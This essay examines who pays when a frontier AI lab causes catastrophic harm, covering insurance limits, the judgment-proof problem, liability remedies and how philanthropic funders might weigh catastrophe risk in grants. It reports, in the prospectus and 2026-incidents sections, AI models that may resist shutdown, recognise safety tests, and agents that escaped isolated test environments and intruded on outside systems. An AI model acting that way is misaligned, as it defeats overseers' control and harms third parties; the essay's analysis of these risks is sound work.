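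The lab's insurers may pay part of the claim. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that general liability policies may cover injuries and physical damage, while some cyber policies may cover data breaches. Few policies mention AI, and courts tend to read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour, so insurance has probably covered most small AI accidents so far. But policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and critical infrastructure failures, and they cap the payment for any single claim. Insurers are also excluding AI by name. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions in general liability filings across 49 US states by mid-2026.

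In 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic agreed that year to pay five times as much to settle a copyright case. OpenAI considered setting aside investors' money for claims or creating a captive, an insurer that the policyholder owns. A captive with no outside backing does not increase the amount victims can collect.

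Insurers can pay for a thousand unrelated car crashes out of the premiums of drivers who didn't crash, but a flaw in a widely used AI model could hurt thousands of customers on the same day. An insurance specialist quoted by Asianet Newsable said insurers can't afford this kind of "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

The lab has to pay the rest from its own assets. If it can't, it goes bankrupt, and its victims share what is left with its other creditors. Shareholders and donors owe nothing beyond what they have already paid. Investors who sold before the accident normally keep their gains. The victims and their own insurers bear the remaining loss, unless a government compensates them at taxpayers' expense.

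The table shows who would pay for losses of different sizes at an illustrative lab with $300 million of insurance and $130 billion of cash.

| Total harm | Insurers pay | The lab pays | Left with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $0.3 billion | $9.7 billion | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $0.3 billion | $99.7 billion | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $0.3 billion | $130 billion | $870 billion (87%) |
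| $10 trillion | $0.3 billion | $130 billion | $9.87 trillion (98.7%) |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that every victim sues and wins, and that the lab has no other creditors. Anthropic has promised at least $417 billion in future payments, mostly for computing equipment, data centres and cloud services, according to Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments*. Suppose an accident does $200 billion of harm, and suppliers claim the full $417 billion with the same priority as the victims. The victims would hold 32% of the claims and collect about $42 billion of the lab's $130 billion in cash, or 21 cents for each dollar of harm, compared with 65 cents if they were the only creditors. In practice, the suppliers would probably get less, since they could rent the computing power to someone else.

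### Why a firm that can't pay takes too little care

Lawyers call people and firms "judgment proof" if they can't pay everything a court says they owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects their behaviour before an accident. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because he loses $30,000 either way.

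Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the harm. The best x for society minimises x + p(x)L. A firm whose assets y are less than L instead minimises x + p(x)y if it cares only about its average loss. It therefore spends too little on care. It may also start a project that it would reject if it bore all the harm. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

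A firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has less reason to buy insurance. If someone with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of liability coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on someone else.

### A $10 trillion accident

As an illustration, a lab with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm creates an expected loss of $100 billion. If the lab has $1.5 trillion to pay with, it bears $15 billion of that expected loss (1% of $1.5 trillion), and other people bear the remaining $85 billion.

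Before Anthropic listed its shares, press reports put its possible valuation at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Anthropic could not use that value to pay victims of a disaster, because it depends on the profits investors expect. After a $10 trillion disaster, governments would probably shut down the lab's models, customers would leave, and the victims' claims would exceed any profit the lab could hope to make. Its shares would be almost worthless, so it could not raise money for the damage by selling new ones. Much smaller shocks have moved AI shares. In September 2026, the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion in two days because traders feared that AI development would slow down, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, though prices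 later recovered.

A lab's other assets are hard to sell in a crisis. Trout points out that they are largely know-how and skilled staff, and that California doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a rival.

Cash is therefore a better measure of what victims could collect. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports that Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, out of $147.4 billion in total assets. If the lab in the example could pay that amount, it would bear $1.3 billion of the expected loss and others would bear $98.7 billion. Even if the listing had added $100 billion, the most that press reports had predicted, the lab's share would be only $2.3 billion.

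Market value still matters for prevention, because shareholders would lose it even though the victims couldn't collect it. Suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.5%, which would be worth up to $50 billion to the world. Owners with $1.5 trillion to lose should be willing to pay up to $7.5 billion for it, while a manager who counted only the lab's cash would pay about $660 million. Neither would buy the safeguard if it cost $20 billion, even though it could be worth more than that to the world.

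Trout doubts that a shortage of assets is the main reason labs take too little care. In 2025 he asked whether they could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He concluded that Google and Microsoft easily could, but many start-ups could not. By June 2026, Anthropic had more than six times that amount in cash, so only a much larger disaster would now bankrupt it. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in reserve. He gives more weight to competition for customers, founders' overconfidence, and the fact that one lab's safety research also benefits rivals that didn't pay for it. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although it did not fund this research.

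His argument means that a larger cash reserve won't necessarily make a lab safer. But a lab that can pay nearly all of a $100 billion loss still can't pay most of a $10 trillion one, and the victims would need the money whatever made the lab careless.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic said advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or gave it a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic also said its own models might resist being shut down and do things their users never intended.

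Anthropic acknowledged that its models may recognise when they are being tested for safety, which makes it harder to know how they would behave otherwise. It also uses its models to develop new ones, and warned that a flaw could pass from one to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Anthropic said that after a catastrophic incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity, and that it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares this to the early days of cyber insurance, when insurers first covered attacks by accident, then excluded them, and finally sold separate policies. The comparison is reassuring for ordinary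 losses but less so for a catastrophe, because selling a new type of policy wouldn't give insurers $10 trillion to pay out.

US companies must disclose risks when they sell shares to the public, and full disclosure helps protect them if investors later say they were misled. Anthropic's warnings are therefore not a forecast, and the company attached no probability to them. The warnings are still unusual. SpaceX, which owns xAI, spent about 38 pages on its risks.

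Shareholders accept the risks disclosed in the prospectus when they invest, but the people a disaster would hurt have not agreed to them. Victims might be able to use the prospectus in court, because it shows that Anthropic foresaw the kind of harm they suffered. They would still have to prove that Anthropic was careless, and even if they won, the company might not have enough money to compensate them.

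### The incidents of 2026

AI agents harmed outsiders several times in 2026. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July hit a company that had not agreed to take part in the test. Other labs then checked their own systems. Anthropic found that its agents had also broken out of a supposedly isolated test environment, and Google and Meta made similar disclosures. According to Hindustan Times, Reuters counted more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI that became public within two months.

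Those affected included governments and ChatGPT users. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the United Nations that OpenAI's agents had broken into a government health data portal in June. OpenAI later apologised and promised to set up a task force with local experts. Its agents also read public information on the websites of two US agencies, where OpenAI said it found no security breach. In addition, the agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

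The incidents show that a lab's tests can harm people who are not its customers, but the harm was limited. Altman called the Hugging Face attack the most severe event OpenAI had seen, but the reports describe intrusions and leaked data, not deaths or physical destruction. OpenAI and Anthropic could almost certainly have paid for all the damage. Victims may still go without compensation, because someone whose picture leaked may have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

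Anthropic looked for escapes only after another lab had disclosed one, which is the most worrying detail. Nobody claims compensation for damage they haven't noticed, so a lab has no financial reason to prevent it.

### Is the catastrophic tail real?

Some of the people closest to the technology think the harm could be far worse. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Trout, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has put the chance at 10% to 20% over three decades. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the labs were "gambling with our lives". They worry that systems able to act on their own, recognise when they are being tested and help design their successors could escape human control before anyone has found a way to stop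 them.

Others expect harms that existing institutions can handle. Bloomberg Law's article argues that most AI accidents could be severe without being catastrophic. Its examples are an agent that makes unauthorised transactions, a cyberattack that spreads through a shared supplier, and a robot that injures workers. Courts and insurers already deal with losses like these. Trout adds that labs have good reason to prevent accidents that hurt customers, because they also lose sales, and that customers are slow to use unreliable systems for important work such as core banking.

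Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also expects people to solve the technical problems of controlling AI piece by piece. But he designed his proposal mainly for the gravest harms, and Trout thinks commercial pressure fails to prevent rare disasters in particular. Their arguments are good evidence that institutions can contain ordinary accidents, but they give little reason to think that nothing worse will happen.

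Critics also question the labs' motives. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said the calls for caution seemed intended to win over investors before the labs went public, and could help the largest labs shut out smaller rivals. Those motives may explain some of what executives say, but they explain Coxon's resignation less well, and the warnings could be true even if they benefit the labs.

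The estimates are a weaker point. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so Hubinger and Hinton can't check their figures against past cases the way an insurer can with house fires. Experts who work on the danger may overestimate it, and skeptics may have paid it less attention.

Much of the disagreement is about whether institutions can learn from accidents quickly enough. Learning this way works well if each accident is small enough to survive and leaves time to respond before the next. The incidents of 2026 support both sides. The labs disclosed them and OpenAI paused its training, which is how containment should work. But agents kept getting past controls after the first disclosure, and companies found some escapes only when they went looking for them.

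A funder can take the risk of extreme AI disasters seriously without accepting a 10% chance of extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary AI accidents cost $5 billion a year. A $10 trillion disaster would add the same expected cost if its annual chance were one in 2,000. Ignoring such disasters requires confidence that the chance is well below that, and little in the evidence for containment justifies such confidence.

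### Remedies for a harm larger than the firm

Strict liability can make a firm less careful than negligence would when the harm exceeds the firm's assets. Suppose a lab has $300 billion to lose and can halve a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster by spending $2 billion on a safeguard. Under strict liability, the safeguard cuts the lab's expected payment from $3 billion to $1.5 billion, which saves less than the safeguard costs. Under negligence, if courts treat the safeguard as reasonable care, a lab that buys it owes nothing, so spending $2 billion saves the full $3 billion.

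Under a negligence rule, a court has to decide which safeguards a careful lab would have used, and there is no settled standard for frontier AI. A lab that met the standard would owe victims nothing for a disaster that happened anyway, which would give it too much reason to build dangerous systems.

Punitive damages, which exceed the harm done, could make a lab pay for the risk of a disaster while it still has the money. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed them for smaller harms that suggest a risk of something uninsurable. Suppose 1,000 small accidents happen for every $10 trillion disaster with the same cause. Charging an extra $10 billion for each small accident would make the lab pay the full expected cost of the disaster. If there were only 20 small accidents for every disaster, the charge would be $500 billion, which the lab couldn't pay even once.

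Nobody knows the real ratio, so judges and juries would have to guess it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises other objections, including that the proposal might violate the constitutional right to due process and would give labs a very noisy signal about what to fix. A charge of that size would also give labs a strong reason to hide near misses, and outsiders learned about many of the 2026 incidents from the labs.

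Compulsory insurance would make labs pay in advance for some of the harm they might cause. Shavell showed that firms take the right amount of care if insurers can observe their precautions and charge careless firms more. When insurers can't observe precautions, a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take any. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also warns that such requirements can shut out firms with few assets whose activity is worthwhile.

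CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers currently can't tell which models their customers run or whether the safety controls those customers claim to have exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to check such claims. Trout proposes requiring labs to insure only against catastrophic risks, ideally through one specialised insurer that they own together. That insurer would have a reason to inspect its members and pay for safety research. Labs could not meet the requirement with their own captive insurers.

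Even that insurer would run out of money after a $10 trillion loss. The $20 billion that Trout treats as the commercial limit would cover 0.2% of the loss. The entire surplus of US property and casualty insurers, about $1.1 trillion, would cover 11% and leave nothing for other claims.

In the nuclear industry, the law makes plant operators alone liable for accidents, requires them to carry insurance and caps what they owe. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes similar rules for AI developers, with a cap well above what they could pay from their own funds. The cap makes the risk easier to insure, but any harm beyond it falls on victims or the state.

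*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government charge labs for bearing that risk as insurer of last resort, with premiums based on how dangerous each lab is. If the 1% chance of a $10 trillion loss were annual, the fair premium would be $100 billion a year. Anthropic could not pay that, since its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. Such a premium would force a lab to become safer or close, which is the right result if the 1% is correct and a serious mistake if it is far too high. No premium can provide compensation for extinction, because the government could not pay out either.

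Legal caps on fines recreate the judgment-proof problem for wealthy firms. If a law caps a fine at $10 million, a lab with $130 billion risks a fine of at most $10 million, however much harm it might cause. Capped fines work better for small duties that an inspector can check before any accident. A 50% chance of a $10 million fine should persuade a lab to run a $3 million safety test, but not a $50 million one. A cap set at a percentage of revenue would grow with the lab, but it still wouldn't depend on the harm.

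Ball would reduce liability instead. Labs that chose to meet the standards of a government-licensed private body would be protected from damages claims over their customers' misuse. If someone used a model to cause a $10 trillion disaster, this would take away little of the victims' compensation, because a lab with $130 billion could have paid only about 1% of their claims. The same lab could have fully compensated the victims of a $10 billion attack, so they would lose a much larger share of what they were owed. Their protection would depend on whether the private bodies prevented attacks better than the fear of lawsuits does.

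Shavell also considered extending liability to people connected with the firm. This reduces risk only if they have assets and can control what the firm does, and few of Anthropic's backers have both. Google and Amazon have the money, but their shares carry no votes. The founders do have votes, but most of their wealth is in shares that would collapse. Under extended liability, a philanthropic funder could lose everything it owns rather than a bounded amount. That might make funders much more careful about which labs they back, but it would drive away the cautious ones first, and all funders together could not pay for a $10 trillion disaster.

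Criminal penalties and direct safety rules don't depend on a firm's wealth. An executive can go to prison even if the company is bankrupt, and a regulator can forbid a release before anyone is hurt. Shavell cautions that safety rules are only as good as the regulator's knowledge, a serious limit when Anthropic says it can't fully test its own models.

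## Weighing benefit, cost and catastrophic harm

A funder will probably never have to pay for a disaster at a lab it backed, but it can still count the possible harm against the grant. The method many large philanthropists use to judge risky grants tends to leave that harm out.

### Hits-based giving

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky described what he called hits-based giving, in which a funder expects most of its grants to fail and relies on a few enormous successes to make up for them. Open Philanthropy said it would support work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the policy, compares two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 early deaths, while the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and would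 otherwise achieve nothing. Both have an expected value of 500 early deaths prevented.

The approach has had some famous successes. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the farm research that started the Green Revolution, which may have saved a billion people from starvation. The March of Dimes funded Jonas Salk's work on a polio vaccine when many scientists doubted it. Open Philanthropy reasoned the same way about OpenAI in 2017, saying it would invest a lot in reducing AI risk for "a relatively small chance of very large impact".

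Hits-based giving assumes that a failed grant loses only the money. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* interprets it this way, describing a policy under which 90% of grants have zero impact. But a grant to a frontier lab can also fail by making a disaster more likely. One critic objected to comparing such giving with prospecting for gold, because a prospector can't find a negative amount of gold. Jaan Tallinn thinks technology investors make a similar mistake when they assume that AI companies, like ordinary start-ups, rarely do more harm than good.

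Karnofsky advised funders to consider how much damage a misguided project could do, and to be more cautious if it could do a lot. Coefficient Giving now adds that failed bets can have real downsides and that its own estimates are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. These warnings are sensible, but a funder still has to decide how much weight to give the possible damage.

Making more grants raises the chance of a catastrophe as well as the chance of a huge success. If each of 100 grants independently has a 4% chance of a huge success and a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the funder has a 98% chance of at least one huge success and a 9.5% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. A huge success can make up for 99 wasted grants, but probably not for a catastrophe.

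### Adding catastrophe to the calculation

The usual value of a grant is:

pB − c

Here p is the chance of success, B is the benefit if it succeeds, and c is the cost. To include catastrophe, the funder subtracts one more term:

pB − c − ΔqH

H is the harm a catastrophe would do, and Δq is how much the grant changes the probability of one. Δq is negative if the grant makes a catastrophe less likely. B should exclude any effect on the risk of catastrophe, or the funder will count that effect twice.

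Consider a gift of $30 million, the size of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide how much to spend on safety. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies that figure to AI. If a catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive, the harm would be:

8 billion × $10 million = $80 quadrillion

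If extinction is counted as an $80 quadrillion loss, a $30 million gift that raises the chance of extinction by 3.75 in 10 billion causes $30 million in expected harm, as much as the gift itself.

Suppose the gift has a 10% chance of producing $3 billion of ordinary benefits, such as useful products and scientific discoveries. Without the catastrophe term, its expected value is $300 million minus its $30 million cost, or $270 million. The table includes the catastrophe term for different values of Δq.

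| Effect on the chance of catastrophe | Value of that effect | Total value of the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 1 in a million | +$80 billion | +$80.3 billion |
| Lowers it by 1 in a billion | +$80 million | +$350 million |
| None | $0 | +$270 million |
| Raises it by 1 in a billion | −$80 million | +$190 million |
| Raises it by 1 in 100 million | −$800 million | −$530 million |
| Raises it by 1 in a million | −$80 billion | −$79.7 billion |

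If the total chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%, a one-in-a-million change in probability is only one fifty-thousandth of that risk, but it is worth almost 300 times the gift's ordinary value. Whether the gift raises or lowers the risk therefore matters far more than whether the funder pays $30 million or $60 million.

The same formula strongly supports gifts that reduce the risk. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is worthwhile under most of his assumptions, even if future generations are given no weight. His main estimate of the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP. Spending nothing is best in some cases, mainly when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

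His assumptions also give a rough estimate of what safety spending is worth. He assumes a 1% risk of extinction, at most half of which spending can remove. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. If GDP is about $29 trillion, as in the United States, the first $30 million lowers the risk by about 3.6 in a billion. If each life in the world's population is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth about $290 million, nearly ten times its cost.

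A funder could use this price to test Tallinn's policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. If his $60 million investment in Anthropic raised the chance of extinction by 1 in a million, offsetting that increase would take about $8.3 billion of safety spending. His $15.6 billion stake would cover that if he could sell the shares and spend the money before the catastrophe happened. But nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety work removes, and Jones tries values from no effect to almost complete success.

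The value of H is also open to dispute. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that Jones treats extinction as the sum of individual deaths, which may not match what societies will pay to prevent it. She tests this against US spending on asteroid defence, roughly $3 billion, which she guesses halved the danger. That implies a value of only about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of Jones's comparable figure.

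People may care less about extinction than the sum implies. Chevalier's other explanation is that the public can't judge very small risks well enough to demand more spending. This seems more likely, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Even at $0.75 million a life, H would be $6 quadrillion, so an increase in risk of 5 in a billion would cancel the $30 million gift. Counting future generations would raise H.

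### Why a clean record proves little

Frontier labs have not caused a catastrophe in the 11 years since OpenAI's founding. To see how much this proves, assume that the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, r. The chance of 11 years without one is then (1 − r)^11.

| Annual risk | Chance of 11 years without a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 24% | 5% |

The record is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with an annual risk of up to about 24%. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true risk could be close to zero. Ruling out an annual risk above 1% in this way would take about 298 years without such an event.

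The record is some evidence that the risk is low. Someone who began by thinking that annual risks of 1% and 10% were equally likely should now give the lower figure a probability of about 74%. But one more clean year would only reduce the upper limit on the annual risk from 24% to 22%.

The calculation assumes that each year is independent and that the risk is constant. The second assumption is almost certainly wrong, because the systems of 2016 could not have done what those of 2026 can. If only the last two years are relevant, the upper limit rises to 78%. The record is also biased when the catastrophe is extinction, because anyone alive to check it will find that humanity has survived so far, however unlikely that was.

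Scientists can estimate some rare risks without waiting for a disaster. Chevalier puts the annual chance of an asteroid that could end civilisation at roughly 1 in 700,000. Astronomers also track individual asteroids and revise the chance that each will hit the Earth. For 2024 YR4, which is large enough to destroy a city, that chance briefly reached 3% in February 2025. There is no comparable way to predict what an AI system will do, so near misses such as the 2026 escapes are more informative than the absence of a catastrophe.

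Even with a perfect estimate of r, the funder could not calculate Δq from it, because a lab could make a very dangerous field slightly safer or a fairly safe one more dangerous.

### Should tiny probabilities decide?

One objection is that a sensible funder should not base any decision on a probability of 4 in 10 billion. Otherwise, anyone could win an argument by describing a large enough disaster. A stranger could demand $30 million by claiming that refusal might doom humanity, and the funder could hardly prove that the chance was below 4 in 10 billion.

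Jones partly answers this objection by arguing that the total risk from AI is large enough to take seriously. He told Stanford GSB (2026) that people don't need to believe in a 90% risk, since "even if the probability is 1%" large action is worthwhile. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But one gift changes the total risk only slightly, so the objection still applies to Δq.

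A funder could ignore any change in the chance of catastrophe smaller than, say, 1 in 10 million. That would stop the stranger, but it would allow many funders to do serious harm together. If 100,000 gifts each raised the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 20 million, they would raise it by 0.5 percentage points in total, and every funder would have ignored its own share. A funder using this cut-off would also ignore the benefit of a small gift to safety research.

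A better response is to require a specific explanation of how the money would change the risk. Unlike the stranger's threat, a gift that pays for computing power has a plausible route to harm, because it lets a lab train a more capable model sooner and leaves less time to test it. A funder that can describe such a route should take seriously whether the gift raises or lowers the risk, even if nobody can tell 4 in 10 billion from 40 in 10 billion.

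### When nobody knows the sign

Many funders of frontier labs can't tell whether Δq is positive or negative. Tallinn says this uncertainty comes up repeatedly when his advisers debate grants. When nobody can estimate Δq, funders may be tempted to set it to zero and go back to pB − c.

But the result depends on an exact balance between the chances of raising and lowering the risk. Suppose the funder in the earlier example thinks the gift will either raise or lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in a million. If both are equally likely, the effects cancel out and the gift is still worth $270 million. If the chance of the harmful effect is 51%, the gift is worth minus $1.3 billion, and if it is 49%, the gift is worth $1.9 billion.

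No adviser can distinguish a 49% chance from a 51% chance on a question like this. A funder could spend months improving its estimate of the ordinary benefits without making the answer clearer. Research is worth paying for if it could substantially change the 50% estimate, for example by showing whether the lab's rivals copy its precautions.

### The risk of declining

Refusing to fund a careful lab can make a catastrophe more likely if the lab runs out of money and a careless one takes its place. Δq therefore has to compare funding the lab with what would happen without the funding, not with a world in which nobody builds AI.

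In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much stronger argument against delay. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. Everyone now alive will otherwise die eventually, and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Considering only people who already exist, he concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

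His argument makes B far larger than the $3 billion in the earlier example. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly 2.5 million die in half a month. If advanced AI would end all those deaths as soon as it arrived, getting it half a month earlier would be worth an increase in extinction risk of about 3 in 10,000. If AI has only a 1% chance of doing this, the acceptable increase falls to about 3 in a million. Both figures are far above the level at which the earlier example turned negative.

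This is the best case for a gift that speeds up the field, but it depends on a contested moral choice. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, Bostrom emphasised that he had left out the view that reducing existential risk comes first. If future generations count, they lose everything to extinction and little to a delay of half a month. Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in the present circumstances.

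According to Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a blog post that quotes Bostrom's abstract, his preferred strategy under many assumptions is to build the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Even on his view, a gift that sped up a lab but made it less able to pause could be a mistake. A funder that relies on his argument should want proof that someone can stop the release.

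### Rewards that never fall below zero

A funder that counts catastrophic harm may still be competing with investors who don't. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (Ofer and Cotton-Barratt, 2022) describes this problem in a market for charitable results. Investors pay for a project early and receive certificates, and if the project turns out well, a donor rewards them by buying the certificates. If it does terrible harm, the certificates are worth nothing, the same as if it had no effect.

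A project with a 10% chance of doing $1 million of good and a 90% chance of doing $1 million of harm has an expected value of minus $800,000. But if donors will pay $1 million for the good result, the project's certificates are worth $100,000 on average, so investors can profit from it even if everybody agrees that it is a bad idea.

Shares in a frontier lab work in much the same way. Because of limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested, whether the lab fails quietly or causes a disaster, while their possible gain has no cap. This gives investors an incentive to back labs whose outcomes could be extremely good or extremely bad. A philanthropist whose reputation grows with a lab's success has a similar incentive, though a disaster would damage that reputation.

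Donors could pay only for projects that looked beneficial before they began. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that this would work well, partly because one careless buyer is enough to keep a project's price high. Hindsight bias is another reason, since people who know that a gamble succeeded tend to overestimate how good it looked beforehand. A foundation that praises its early bet on a lab after the lab's shares have risen sharply could make the same mistake.

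Impact Markets, a team building such a marketplace, replied that prize contests and ordinary financial markets already reward success without penalizing harm, and that prizes don't routinely cause catastrophes. The team also said it could remove dangerous projects from its site. This reply is reasonable for most prizes, which couldn't cause a catastrophe anyway, but it is much less reassuring for AI labs, where a short period without serious harm is little evidence of safety. Hypercerts, which also promotes retroactive rewards, advises against using them for projects that could do significant harm, because it has no way to impose penalties later.

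Commenters proposed making participants deposit money that they would lose if a project proved harmful. In the $1 million example, investors would lose the deposit 90% of the time, so a deposit of just over $111,000 would remove their expected profit. The idea is impractical for rare catastrophes. If investors expect to make $100 million from a lab and the chance of catastrophe is 1 in a million, the deposit would have to be $100 trillion. Insurance has a similar limit. A philanthropic funder therefore can't treat a high share price or other investors' enthusiasm as evidence that a lab does more good than harm.

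### Three decision rules compared

Funders can deal with this uncertainty in different ways. Suppose a lab asks a foundation for $30 million in general support. Half the foundation's advisers think the gift would keep a careful lab in the lead and lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 in a million. The other half think it would speed up the field and raise the chance by 1 in a million. The foundation gives both views equal weight.

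The lab would also accept the $30 million as a restricted gift for outside experts to test its models. All the advisers think this would lower the chance of catastrophe, by 0.1 to 0.3 in a million and by 0.2 on average. The ordinary benefits are too small to affect either result.

| Rule | General support | Outside testing | The foundation's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | $40 billion | $16 billion | General support |
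| No credible estimate above a rise of 0.5 in a million | Fails | Passes | Outside testing |
| Pay only if all credible estimates show a benefit | Fails | Passes | Outside testing |

Expected value uses all the advisers' estimates and allows the foundation to take a good gamble, but small changes in the advisers' weights can reverse the choice. If the foundation gave the pessimistic advisers 60% of the weight, the two gifts would be equally good. If it gave them more than about two-thirds, general support would do harm on average.

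A limit on the worst case protects against a disaster even when the foundation thinks it unlikely. Coefficient Giving comes close to this rule when it says it looks for grants whose worst case is "acceptable". But somebody has to choose the limit, and if the foundation had allowed a rise of up to 2 in a million, general support would have passed as well. The limit also has to apply to the probability of catastrophe, because almost any payment to a frontier lab could conceivably contribute to extinction.

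Requiring agreement only on the sign of a grant's effect avoids false precision. The foundation doesn't need to know whether outside testing lowers the risk by 0.1 or 0.3 in a million, since both figures support paying for it. But a single eccentric adviser could block every grant, so the foundation should decide whose estimates count before it hears them. The rule also favours inaction. If most informed people thought that refusing a grant would let a reckless lab take the lead, waiting for unanimity could be dangerous.

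The best first test for a gift to a frontier lab seems to be whether there is agreement that its expected net effect is positive. The foundation can then use expected value to choose among the gifts that pass. It will reject some gifts that were worth the risk, but without this test, a decision involving billions of dollars' worth of expected harm would depend on whether a guess is 49% or 51%. A gift restricted to outside testing must also add to what the lab already spends on testing. Otherwise it would in effect be general support, and would fail.

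### Evidence that should stop further payments

A funder that expects most grants to fail can easily excuse a bad one. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, acknowledges that it is harder to learn from failures when they are common. For every grant, it asks what success would look like and how the grant could fail, then compares the results with its expectations. A funder of a frontier lab should also write down, before the first payment, what would make it stop funding the lab.

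A broken or abandoned safeguard is the clearest example. Suppose the foundation that gave equal weight to the optimists and pessimists had chosen general support. It estimates a 30% chance that the lab would drop a written promise to pause if the optimists are right, and a 90% chance if the pessimists are. If the lab then drops the promise, the weight on the pessimists should rise from 50% to 75%, and the expected value of another such gift falls from $40 billion to about minus $20 billion. The foundation should then stop giving general support, even if the lab had a good business reason for dropping the promise.

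Other evidence can have the same effect:

- The lab conceals a serious incident, or the same kind of escape happens again after the lab claims to have fixed it.
- The lab removes the funder's right to inspect, approve or object.
- Rivals answer each of the lab's releases by testing their own models less.
- After two or three years, nobody can name a decision that the funder's involvement changed.
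- Commercial investors will now supply the money on the same terms, so the payment adds little except the funder's endorsement.

A stronger model, a higher valuation or another year without a catastrophe should not by itself justify a further payment. The lab could achieve all three while making a catastrophe more likely. Money already spent is no reason to continue either, since the funder can't recover it by giving more.

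A donor who pays in instalments can respond to such evidence by withholding the next payment, but a shareholder can only refuse to join later rounds or sell to someone else. A funder that doubts it can tell in advance whether its money will do more good than harm should therefore prefer small, staged payments.
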